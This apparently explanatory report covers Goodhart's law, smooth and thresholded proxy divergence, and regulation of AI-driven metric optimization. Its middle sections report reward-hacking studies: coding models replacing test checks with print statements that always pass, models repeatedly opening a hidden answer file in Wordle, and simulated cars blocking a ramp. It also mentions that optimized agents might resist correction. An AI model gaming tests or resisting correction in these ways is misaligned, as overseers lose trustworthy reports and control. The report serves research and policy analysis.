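# Precautionary versus adaptive governance of AI-driven metric optimization

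## What is proxy divergence, and why does its shape matter for policy?

Proxy divergence is the gap that opens between a measurable score (the *proxy*) and what people want it to stand for (the *target*) as a system pushes harder on the score. Many AI systems are built to raise such scores. A recommendation system picks videos that lengthen watch time. Developers train a chatbot to earn high marks from a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how people would rate each answer. The target, such as the viewer's wellbeing or a useful answer, is usually slow or expensive to measure, so developers use a proxy instead. Raising the proxy often improves the target for a while, but the two can later diverge, either gradually or suddenly.

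Governments and companies can respond to proxy divergence in two broad ways. *Adaptive governance* permits an activity, measures its effects and corrects the rules as results come in. *Precautionary governance* restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, because the harm could be grave or irreversible. How well each works depends on how the gap between proxy and goal grows, and in particular on whether people can use careful measurements to predict the effect of slightly more optimization pressure.

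### A feed that ranks by watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search and suggestion features favoured videos that collected views, which rewarded a racy thumbnail as much as a good video. YouTube's post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* announced that suggestions would now favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, because if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The post cited an immediate rise in watch time as proof that the change was working, but watch time was only the proxy, and the post offered no separate measurement of whether viewers were happier.

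*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system is optimized for its proxy. For a feed, pressure grows when the company trains the ranking model for longer, switches to a more capable one, or lets the model search a larger stock of videos. Researchers often gauge pressure by how far a system's behaviour has moved from its starting point.

Economists described the general pattern long before anyone built such a feed. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. McIntyre (2000) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the shorter, more general version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. (Strathern's "target" is the proxy, the number people chase.) Manheim and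 Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law, a similar warning about social indicators, arguably came first.

How could more watching leave viewers worse off, if nobody forces them to watch? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, answer with a model in which each user has two decision-makers inside. An impulsive one reaches for the next video the way a hand reaches for the next potato chip. A reflective one knows what the evening was supposed to be for, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. With probability p, a video hooks the impulsive side and the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective side decides. After each video the reflective side still wants more with probability q. While it does, a video is worth v to it on average, and every video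 costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, a user who visits the platform gets:

> utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
>
> session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the time when the user is glad to be there, and the second covers the time after the user would rather have left. That extra time lengthens the session and lowers utility, but the platform observes only the session's length.

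Now suppose the platform can adjust a feature of its content, z, and that raising z makes videos both more compulsive and more enjoyable: p equals z, and v equals a starting value plus αz. With W = 1, q = 0.8, a starting value of 1.2 and α = 0.8, the average session at z = 0 lasts 5 videos and gives the user a utility of 1. At z = 0.5, it lasts 6 videos and utility peaks at 2. At about z = 0.81, it lasts 9.2 videos and utility falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user is better off staying away, so session length drops from 9.2 videos to zero.

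In this example, the proxy drops suddenly, but the target declines gradually from z = 0.5, and anyone measuring it would have noticed. An analyst with only session lengths would have seen uninterrupted success until the user quit "cold turkey". This happens even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy and takes watching as a sign that they are. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a different model and reaches a similar result. A feed that optimizes engagement alone can substantially reduce users' utility, however far ahead the platform plans, while a simple policy of more varied recommendations serves users much better with little loss of engagement. Both results are theoretical and don't establish how often real feeds behave this way.

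### Three curves

Plot the target's value against optimization pressure and the curve can take several shapes. Three of them matter for policy.

The mildest shape is a smooth rise and fall. Part of the mechanism is statistical. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, the proxy is the target plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, luck accounts on average for half of a score's lead over the mean. A video that scores 10 points above average is typically 5 points better, and one that scores 20 above is typically 10 better. The gap widens steadily, and a few measurements are enough to forecast it. This kind of noise only slows the target's rise. A fall requires something more, such as the compulsive viewing in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The *turning point* is where the target stops rising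 and starts to fall. Divergence is *smooth* when the gap grows gradually enough for measurements at today's pressure to predict the effect of slightly more pressure.

Divergence can also be *thresholded*, meaning that it stays small up to some level of pressure and then jumps. Manheim and Garrabrant call the mechanism a change in regime. In their model, the target equals the proxy plus one constant when the proxy is at or below some level a, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. If the second constant is much lower, the target falls by the difference as soon as the proxy passes a. Their illustration is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Someone who relates its readings to storm damage in ordinary weather will get the relationship right, but it will fail in a hurricane. More data from below the threshold would not have helped,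 because those data carry no information about the second constant. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes such failures as arriving "often with little or no warning".

So far, though, easing the pressure back below the break would restore the old relationship. The third curve has an irreversible jump. Ecology and climate science have the best vocabulary for it. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". A change can have either quality without the other, and Global Tipping Points (2023) likewise lists abruptness and irreversibility separately.

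There is also a middle case, called hysteresis. *Reflecting on the symmetry of ecosystem tipping points* explains that an ecosystem with hysteresis can recover, but only after conditions have gone back well past the point where it collapsed. A feed could plausibly behave the same way, since users who quit in disgust at this month's settings may not return just because the company restores last month's. Whether a change counts as permanent also depends partly on how long people are willing to wait. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* describes changes that may be irreversible on the time scales that matter to societies, which is also the sensible standard for a regulator.

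### Why a turning point is not a threshold

Writers on Goodhart's law often use "threshold" for both a turning point and a jump. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the true reward ended up below its peak in 19.3% of simulated experiments, and describes the decrease as coming "after some threshold". In the vocabulary above, a rise followed by a fall shows a turning point, but doesn't show whether there was a jump. This section uses "threshold" in the stricter sense found in *Resilience and Resource Management*, where it means a boundary between two regimes.

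This invented example illustrates the difference, and later calculations use it. Suppose a feed optimizes watch time with intensity x, from 0 to 10. Watch time rises with x as long as the feed keeps its users. The effect on the target depends on which of two worlds is real.

In the *smooth world*, the target's value is 8x − x², which peaks at 16 when x = 4, and lowering x again restores the earlier value. In the *threshold world*, the target's value is 4x until x passes an unknown point, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. After that, the value is −L permanently, even if x is lowered again. L is the size of the disaster and can be small or enormous. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a real feed on such a scale.

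| Intensity x | Target, smooth world | Target, threshold world, if still intact | Chance that x has passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 40% |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 50% |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 60% |
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 80% |

From row to row in the smooth world, the target changes by 7, 5, 3, 1 and then −1 over the first five units of intensity. The gains shrink on the way to the peak, so a regulator who tracks them can anticipate the turning point. Missing it slightly also does little harm. The formula equals 16 − (x − 4)², so a feed that overshoots the peak by half a unit loses a quarter of a point.

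In the threshold world, each unit adds exactly 4 to the target until one unit drops it from 4x to −L. Any overshoot, however small, loses the full 4x + L. At x = 4 the target is 16 in both worlds, but the recent record looks better in the dangerous threshold world, where the last unit added 4 points instead of 1.

A smooth decline can still do serious harm. At x = 10, the target in the smooth world is −20, which is worse than a threshold disaster with an L of 10. Real curves can also fall between the two types. Karwowski and colleagues explain the declines they found geometrically. Training improves the system in a straight line until it reaches a limit on what any behaviour could achieve, then follows that limit, sometimes in a direction that hurts the target. This creates a corner in the curve. A small overshoot does little harm, as at any turning point, but the slope before the corner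 does not predict the slope after it.

### What a regulator needs to know

The most useful thing to know is whether present measurements predict the next step. They do when divergence is smooth, provided that someone measures the target. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform cannot tell from session lengths alone whether its changes are helping or hurting users, because sessions get longer either way. Even good measurements of the target apply only to systems like those measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the source of the best-known smooth curves for language models, advises caution in extrapolating them, since more capable systems might learn to manipulate the proxy.

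Arguments for precaution often depend more on whether the damage can be reversed than on the shape of the curve. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. They define the breaking point as the point where proxy and target start to move in opposite directions. That alone would not prevent a developer who overshoots slightly from measuring the loss and stepping back, although they add that in some cases the loss has no limit, which makes a large overshoot much worse. The argument that developers could not step back depends on a further premise, that highly optimized AI agents would tend to act against attempts to correct them, so that people lose control permanently. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute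 part of this premise. Someone who rejects it could accept that the breaking point is impossible to locate in advance and still prefer to measure and adjust.

The *detection lag* is the time between causing a harm and being able to observe it. YouTube could see changes in watch time at once, but finding out whether people are better off takes something more like the experiments Kleinberg and colleagues cite, in which researchers induced people to stay off social media and some of them appeared happier. A lag causes harm even when the curve is smooth. Suppose x rises by one each year and the target's value at each level is known only two years later. In the smooth world, the target first falls in the year x reaches 5, but the regulator learns of this when x is at 7 and the target has dropped to 7. With no lag, the regulator would have stopped with the target at 15. In the threshold world,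 only a warning before the crossing would help, because the loss is permanent once the threshold is crossed.

Lags also make a technology harder to reverse, because people come to depend on it while the evidence accumulates. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as Collingridge's dilemma, in which people at first know too little about a technology to manage its risks, and by the time they know enough, groups that want to keep it stand in the way. YouTube's post shows how such a group could form. YouTube told video creators that more time spent on their videos meant more revenue for them, so anyone who later wanted to reduce watch time would have had to answer to those creators.

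Adaptive governance works best when measurements predict the next step, damage is reversible and the lag is short. As those conditions fail, the case for restricting early gets stronger, but restriction gives up some benefits and doesn't remove all the risk. In the invented example, a regulator who holds x at 2 gives up 4 of the 16 points available in the smooth world, and in the threshold world still has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold.

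## Which shapes have been found when AI systems optimize a proxy?

Experiments with AI systems have found both smooth divergence between proxy and goal and sudden jumps at a threshold. The smooth curves come mostly from language models trained on people's preferences, and some are regular enough to forecast. The jumps come from systems that find a different way to score, such as blocking a road or rewriting the test that grades them. None of these experiments measured a product's effects on its users, so they are better evidence of which shapes can occur than of how often each occurs outside the laboratory.

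### Smooth curves in language models

Plotting the target against optimization pressure requires measuring the target many times, which is expensive if people have to rate the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human raters. They treated the scores of this fixed "gold" model as the truth and used it to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those marks. A smaller model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score was the target, which the team could measure as often as it liked.

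The researchers applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that it becomes likelier to write high-scoring answers. In both cases they measured pressure by KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. That comes to about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

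> best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, which starts at zero. α reflects how much the target gains as the system moves away from its starting behaviour, and β reflects the loss that builds up along the way. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

The gold score R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it happens at d = e^(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its peak score of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 lowers the score to 0.75, about the same as choosing the best of six.

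A developer could predict this peak from measurements well below it. Dividing R by d gives α − βd, a straight line. Measurements at d = 0.5 and d = 1 would give 0.875 and 0.75, so the line reaches zero at d = 4, and the peak lies halfway there, at d = 2. That peak corresponds to choosing among 150 answers, but the measurements would require comparing only about six at a time. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation in a real experiment. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested up to 60,000. They also found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy model grew, so larger proxies could be optimized harder before results got worse.

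Later methods do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. The win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the settings allowed a model to drift far from its starting point, it often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any particular equation. The largest model showed little or no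 decline under one of the three methods, so the pattern isn't universal.

These older results come from models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The gold model and the proxies are reward models built in much the same way, so they may share errors that comparing them can't reveal. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought such manipulation might bring sudden "phase changes".

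### A car that blocks its own lane

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a proxy by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of many sizes and compared the proxy reward with the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell sharply at some network size, where the network's behaviour visibly changed.

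Highway merging is the clearest case. A network controls some cars that need to join a highway from a ramp, while simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which sounds similar. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. The cars already on the highway sped up, and because they far outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose.

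Average speed and average commute time can favour different outcomes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second and cover a 3-kilometre stretch in 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. Average speed rises from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, even counting the stopped car as zero. But the stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, while its commute can grow without limit. Once its trip has lasted more than 500 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

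There is probably no gradual route from merging to blocking. A car that half-merges slows everyone down and gains nothing, so a network is unlikely to settle on a strategy in between. A network capable enough to find the blocking strategy scores higher on the proxy by blocking than by merging.

The change was subtler in the pandemic case. The proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed social distancing earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of trouble. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the public might not have accepted the measures. In the insulin case, the proxy measured health risk, while the true reward measured the patient's expected cost. Larger networks prescribed more insulin, and the true reward fell gradually.

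The experiment shows that a jump can happen with an ordinary-looking proxy, and that a modest increase in capability can be enough to cause it. "Four out of nine" is not an estimate of how common jumps are, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed and three of the four jumps came from the same traffic simulator. The networks were also tiny. In the merging case, Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour came from a model with a single hidden layer of four units.

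### Reward hacking that fades and comes back

More recent work has looked for abrupt changes in language models. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang also gave the models permission to edit the tests but never prompted them to.

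For roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own solutions failed the new tests. By about step 10 they had largely stopped doing this and were trying to solve the problems, but they solved few. From about step 25 they went back to editing the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and they mostly did this for the rest of the 200-step run. The pattern appeared in both models across five repetitions with different random seeds.

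By the end of training, the larger model hacked 99.9% of the time and the smaller one 78.9%. When the researchers locked the tests again, the two models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems without hacking, while versions trained without access to the tests had reached 15.2% and 6.8%. Someone who inspected the training run at step 15 would have seen hacking decline and could reasonably have concluded that the problem was resolving without intervention.

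Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to the scarcity of honest reward, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. A model that solves 15% of problems earns an average of 0.45 points from the tests, while a rewrite that always works earns 3. The training method also grades each answer against other answers to the same problem, so when most attempts fail, a rare success is strongly reinforced, whether or not it is honest. Wu and Tang tested their explanation by changing the supply of honest reward. On easier problems, the larger model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, although the smaller one did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, hacking returned sooner, especially under tighter limits.

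This was a deliberate stress test, and the researchers note that developers can usually just lock the tests. The result shows that the rate of hacking can fall before hacking becomes dominant, but it doesn't show that commercial coding systems go through the same stages.

A jump can also occur without any training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat inside text games so that software could detect every use of them. In one experiment, three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played 20 series of ten Wordle games. The models remembered the earlier games in a series, and the answer was hidden in a file they could find. They often needed several games to discover the file, but after opening it once, they almost always opened it again.

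That pattern has more than one possible cause. A model that has found the file can go straight to it next time, which makes cheating easier. Some series may also have been prone to cheating from the start, which would make repeats common even if one cheat did not make the next more likely. For a monitor, the cause matters less than the fact that several clean games were weak evidence about the following ones. Two other models never cheated in this set-up, so the finding doesn't extend to every system.

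### What makes a curve bend or break

Karwowski and colleagues explain corners in a curve with a geometry that can also produce jumps. They represent a behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the system as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

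A two-dimensional version with invented numbers is easier to picture. Suppose a feed can vary x, the share of videos that match the viewer's interests, and y, the share that are accurate, each between 0 and 1. The target is 2x + y. Watch time is 2x + by, where b is slightly positive if accuracy holds viewers' attention and slightly negative if it bores them. The feed starts with x and y both at 0.5, so the target starts at 1.5.

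If b is 0.1, training moves almost straight to x = 1, reaching it with y at 0.525. x can't increase further, so training then moves along the edge towards y = 1, and the target ends at 3. If b is −0.1, training reaches the edge with y at 0.475 and the target at 2.475, then moves along it to y = 0, and the target falls to 2.

Even in the bad case, the target rises to a sharp peak and then declines steadily as pressure increases, without jumping. A jump appears only between proxies, in the target's value at the end of training. That value is 3 for every positive b and 2 for every negative b, so a tiny change in the proxy can change the outcome. As Karwowski and colleagues put it, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle between proxy and target passes a critical value.

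The jumps in Pan and colleagues' experiments could partly result from comparing separately trained networks of different sizes. A sharp drop between two sizes doesn't rule out a gradual decline during the training of the larger network. Someone monitoring that training run might then have been able to stop it in time.

The same geometry explains why divergence is common but not inevitable, since the edge can lead towards the target or away from it. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from artificial worlds, such as small grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, and they counted any fall, however slight. A different mix of worlds or proxies would have given a different percentage, so the figure does not mean that a real product has a one-in-five chance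 of going wrong.

Another explanation is statistical and depends on how often a proxy makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model as Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the proxy is the target plus random error, and ask what happens as someone selects ever higher scores. If the error is independent of the target, the answer depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

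Two videos illustrate why, an excellent one worth 1 and a worthless one worth 0. To score above a cutoff m, the worthless video needs an error larger than m, while the excellent one needs an error larger than only m − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the excellent video is to score above m, for three illustrative kinds of error.

| Cutoff score | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
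|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With bell-curve errors, huge errors are so rare that a very high score is strong evidence of quality, and more selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, the excellent video's advantage stays the same, so past some point further selection is useless. With power-law errors, large errors are common enough that quality hardly matters at high scores. As selection increases, the target first rises, then falls back towards the average of randomly picked videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it *weak* Goodhart when further selection is useless and *strong* Goodhart when it is harmful.

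A high correlation between proxy and target gives surprisingly little protection. By one estimate for heavy-tailed errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

If the error is independent of the target, however, selection in the power-law example loses its earlier gains but does no worse than a random pick. A disaster requires the largest errors to fall on the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected target can then fall without limit, even if the average error is zero. They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how habit-forming its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scored best on this measure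 had a true satisfaction score of 986, while another version had 56,539.

When the error and the target are linked, the error's tail alone doesn't determine how optimizing the proxy affects the target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which a lighter tail makes the target fall faster. They also show that proxy and target can become uncorrelated among the top scorers while the target keeps improving. A weakening correlation therefore doesn't prove harm, though it is a reason to look more closely.

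Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of several real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is fortunate because they also prove that with heavy-tailed error, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was at the start, even if training penalizes it for drifting from its original behavior. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

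Light tails don't explain the declines in the language-model experiments, because light-tailed, independent noise should never make the target fall. Gao and colleagues noticed this, and attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training examples, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This error is systematic and grows as the system's answers move further from the training data, so the tail of a random error doesn't describe it.

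The distinction weakens one argument for precaution. Maier and colleagues infer from the tail results that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the proxy leaves so much unconstrained. The available measurements don't support that inference for the reward models tested so far. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because systematic mistakes can also lower the target, and nobody can rule them out by checking the tail.

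### Does a jump survive a change of axis or metric?

A curve may look steep only because of how it was plotted. For example, putting optimization pressure on a logarithmic scale can make a gentle slope look like a steep drop, or the reverse. Rescaling an axis can't turn a fall into a rise or remove a true break, however. Increasing a different kind of pressure is a harder test of the curve's shape, and the results often change.

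| Experiment | What the researchers increased | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, highway merging | Network size | True reward fell suddenly |
| Pan and colleagues, road traffic | Precision of the car's controls | True reward fell while the proxy stayed about level |
| Pan and colleagues, Riverraid with jerky movement underpenalized | Network size | No fall in true reward |
| Pan and colleagues, the same Riverraid proxy | Training steps | True reward rose, then fell |
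| Roth and colleagues, three single-player games | Difficulty of the game | Cheating increased steadily for most models |
| Roth and colleagues, Wordle | Number of games played in a row | Cheating often took several games to start, then almost always recurred |

The Riverraid rows show a problem with regulating by a single number. A regulator who tracked only network size would have judged that proxy safe, but longer training would have proved the judgement wrong. A threshold applies to a particular system under a particular kind of optimization pressure, so a proxy may not have a single threshold.

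KL divergence doesn't solve this problem, because a smooth curve against it for one method doesn't guarantee the same for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and that its decline also comes later. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while barely changing the KL divergence.

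The choice of metric can also create a jump. Wu and Tang's models received no reward from the tests unless they passed all of them. Suppose a problem has ten tests and a model passes each one independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the chance of passing all ten rises from 3% to 11% to 35%, so steady progress would look like a sudden breakthrough to anyone watching only the reward.

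This doesn't explain away the return of hacking, because the researchers measured the share of answers that hacked, which can take any value from 0 to 100%. The switch from checks that failed to print statements that always passed was a real change of method. The scoring rule affects how observers see that change, but it may also have helped to cause it. The models lacked reward for honest work, and partial credit would have given them some for honest attempts that nearly worked.

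The jump in the merging simulation passes the metric test more easily, because average speed rose and the average commute got worse at the same network size, and the cars could be seen standing on the ramp. It is not known whether the change would look sudden if plotted against other variables, such as the training time of a single large network.

Averages can also hide jumps. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves combine many questions, and the results for any one question are erratic. For a question asking what is full of holes but still holds water, the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model rated at 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, rated at −0.34, and the top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, rated at 0.55. The average is smooth because different questions go wrong, and sometimes right again, at different levels of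 pressure. In the merging experiment, by contrast, one network controlled all the automated cars, so they all stopped merging at the same time and the average fell.

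## What policy works best if the gap grows smoothly?

If the gap grows smoothly, adaptive governance is usually the best policy, because a measurement at the current setting shows which way to adjust it and a small error does little harm. But stepwise correction can do worse than a crude fixed limit when measurements arrive late.

### Following the slope

In the smooth world of the invented feed, the target's value is 8x − x², so its slope is 8 − 2x. At x = 8 the slope is −8, which means that lowering the feed's intensity would help. At x = 2 it is 4, so raising the intensity would help. A regulator who can measure the slope doesn't need to know where the peak is. Suppose each review moves x by k times the slope:

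> new x = x + k(8 − 2x)

With k = 0.25, a feed that starts at x = 8 moves to 6, 5 and then 4.5, and the target rises from 0 to 12, 15 and then 15.75. Each review halves the distance to the peak at x = 4, because the new distance is 1 − 2k times the old one.

Raising k gets the feed to the peak faster until k = 0.5, where it arrives in one review. Between 0.5 and 1, the feed overshoots but lands closer to the peak at each review. At k = 1 it alternates between 8 and 0 forever, and any larger k sends it further from the peak at every review.

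### Late measurements

This all assumes that measurements are up to date. If each one is a review old, k must stay below 0.5 instead of 1. At k = 0.5, which reached the peak in one step with current measurements, x now goes from 8 to 4, 0, 0, 4, 8 and 8, then repeats the cycle. The first correction is right, but the next measurement was taken when x was still 8, so the regulator cuts again. The target averages 5.3 points over a full cycle, whereas keeping x fixed at 2 would yield 12.

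Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the general limit while studying neural networks trained on many machines at once, where updates also arrive late. With the feed's numbers, their formula becomes:

> k must stay below sin(π/(4τ + 2))

Here τ is the delay, counted in reviews. The limit is 1 with no delay, 0.5 with a delay of one review, 0.31 with two and 0.22 with three. For long delays, the step has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the delay.

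Reviewing more often doesn't get around this. Suppose a regulator switches from yearly to monthly reviews, but the measurements are still a year old. The delay is now 12 reviews and the limit on k falls to about 0.06, so the limit on a year's total correction rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, on bowl-shaped curves, acting every round on stale data is no better than waiting for each step's result before taking the next. A slow regulator should therefore make one change at a time, wait to see its effect, and spend any spare money on measuring sooner.

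Delay can turn a reversible problem into a permanent one. Lawson and Braverman (2022), in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, modelled a fishery whose quotas depend on an old count of the fish. The delay doesn't change the best possible yield, but it can make that yield unsustainable or wipe out the stock. For example, if the quota is half the last count, and the stock has fallen from 100 tonnes at that count to 50 now, filling the quota takes every fish. The stock collapses entirely because the quota is based on old information, since the population's growth curve has no jumps.

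### Where the slope comes from

Ecologists have spent decades working out how to manage a system while still learning how it responds. The founding text of this approach, called adaptive management, is the ecologist C. S. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary from IIASA, the Austria-based institute where Holling led the work, describes a programme that "responds to its effects as it proceeds".

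There is a passive and an active way to do this. In *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, Walters and Holling (1990) call management passive when managers fit a single best model to past data, act as though it were correct, and update it as new data come in. Active managers consider several models and choose policies partly to learn from the results. A passive company would plot users' wellbeing against intensity for past months and set x where wellbeing appears to peak. An active one would give different groups of users different values of x.

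Passive learning is cheaper in the short run, but it mixes the effects of policy with those of everything else that changed at the same time. Walters and Holling note that some fisheries with more than 50 years of monitoring still had bitter disputes about whether fishing or the environment caused their declines. Passive managers can also miss a better policy because they never try it. For sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River, one analysis put the value of moving to a larger stock at up to half a billion dollars, but nobody could confirm that without letting the stock grow.

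An experiment also has to be large enough to have a detectable effect. Walters and Holling report that in their calculations the best choice was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because minor experiments have drawbacks and reveal little. In the feed example, moving x from 5 to 5.1 lowers the target by 0.2 points, which is too little for a survey with an error of 1 point to detect. Moving x to 7 lowers the target by 8 points, which the survey would detect. The larger move is acceptable only if the company can reverse it, and Bond (2012) notes in *Learning about Regime Shifts in Resource Management* that irreversible thresholds can limit experimentation.

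Experiments are much easier to justify when managers have many similar units, such as separate lakes. In one of Walters and Holling's examples, a new policy halves the yield if it fails and raises it by 20% if it works. If every unit must have the same policy, and managers ignore the value of learning, trying it is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below 2/7. With ten units, managers can try the policy on a few and spare the rest. Online platforms routinely do this in A/B tests, which show different versions to different users.

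However, small trials can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, recalls that government biologists wanted to test the Fraser River idea at one or a few spawning sites. He and his colleague Ray Hilborn objected that salmon might recolonise abandoned sites only once numbers had risen across the whole river. Similarly, video makers are unlikely to change what they produce because of a test on 1% of a feed's viewers.

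Regulators of duck hunting in North America follow the full adaptive management cycle. Each year they choose between a closed season and restrictive, moderate or liberal rules, as Williams and Brown (2013) describe in *Adaptive Management*. Four models of the mallard population make competing predictions, surveys show which came closest, and the more accurate models get more weight in the next year's decision. Such successes are uncommon. Of the 25 planning exercises Walters had taken part in by 1997, seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. He blames cost, fear of harming sensitive species, officials protecting their own programmes, and a belief that more detailed modelling could replace experiments.

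### A charge or a fixed limit?

A regulator who knows which way to move still has to choose between two methods. It can charge companies for the activity and let them decide how much to do, or it can set a fixed limit. With perfect information, the two could achieve the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator is unsure of the companies' costs.

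In another invented example, a company operating at intensity x gains 10 − x from an extra unit of intensity, plus or minus 1, and only the company knows whether its gains are high or low. The harm from an extra unit (the *marginal harm*) is 6 at x = 4 and rises from there. On average, the best x is 4. A charge of 6 per unit leads the company to choose 5 if its gains are high and 3 if they are low, while a limit of 4 produces 4 either way. The table compares the results of the charge and the limit with the best choice in hindsight.

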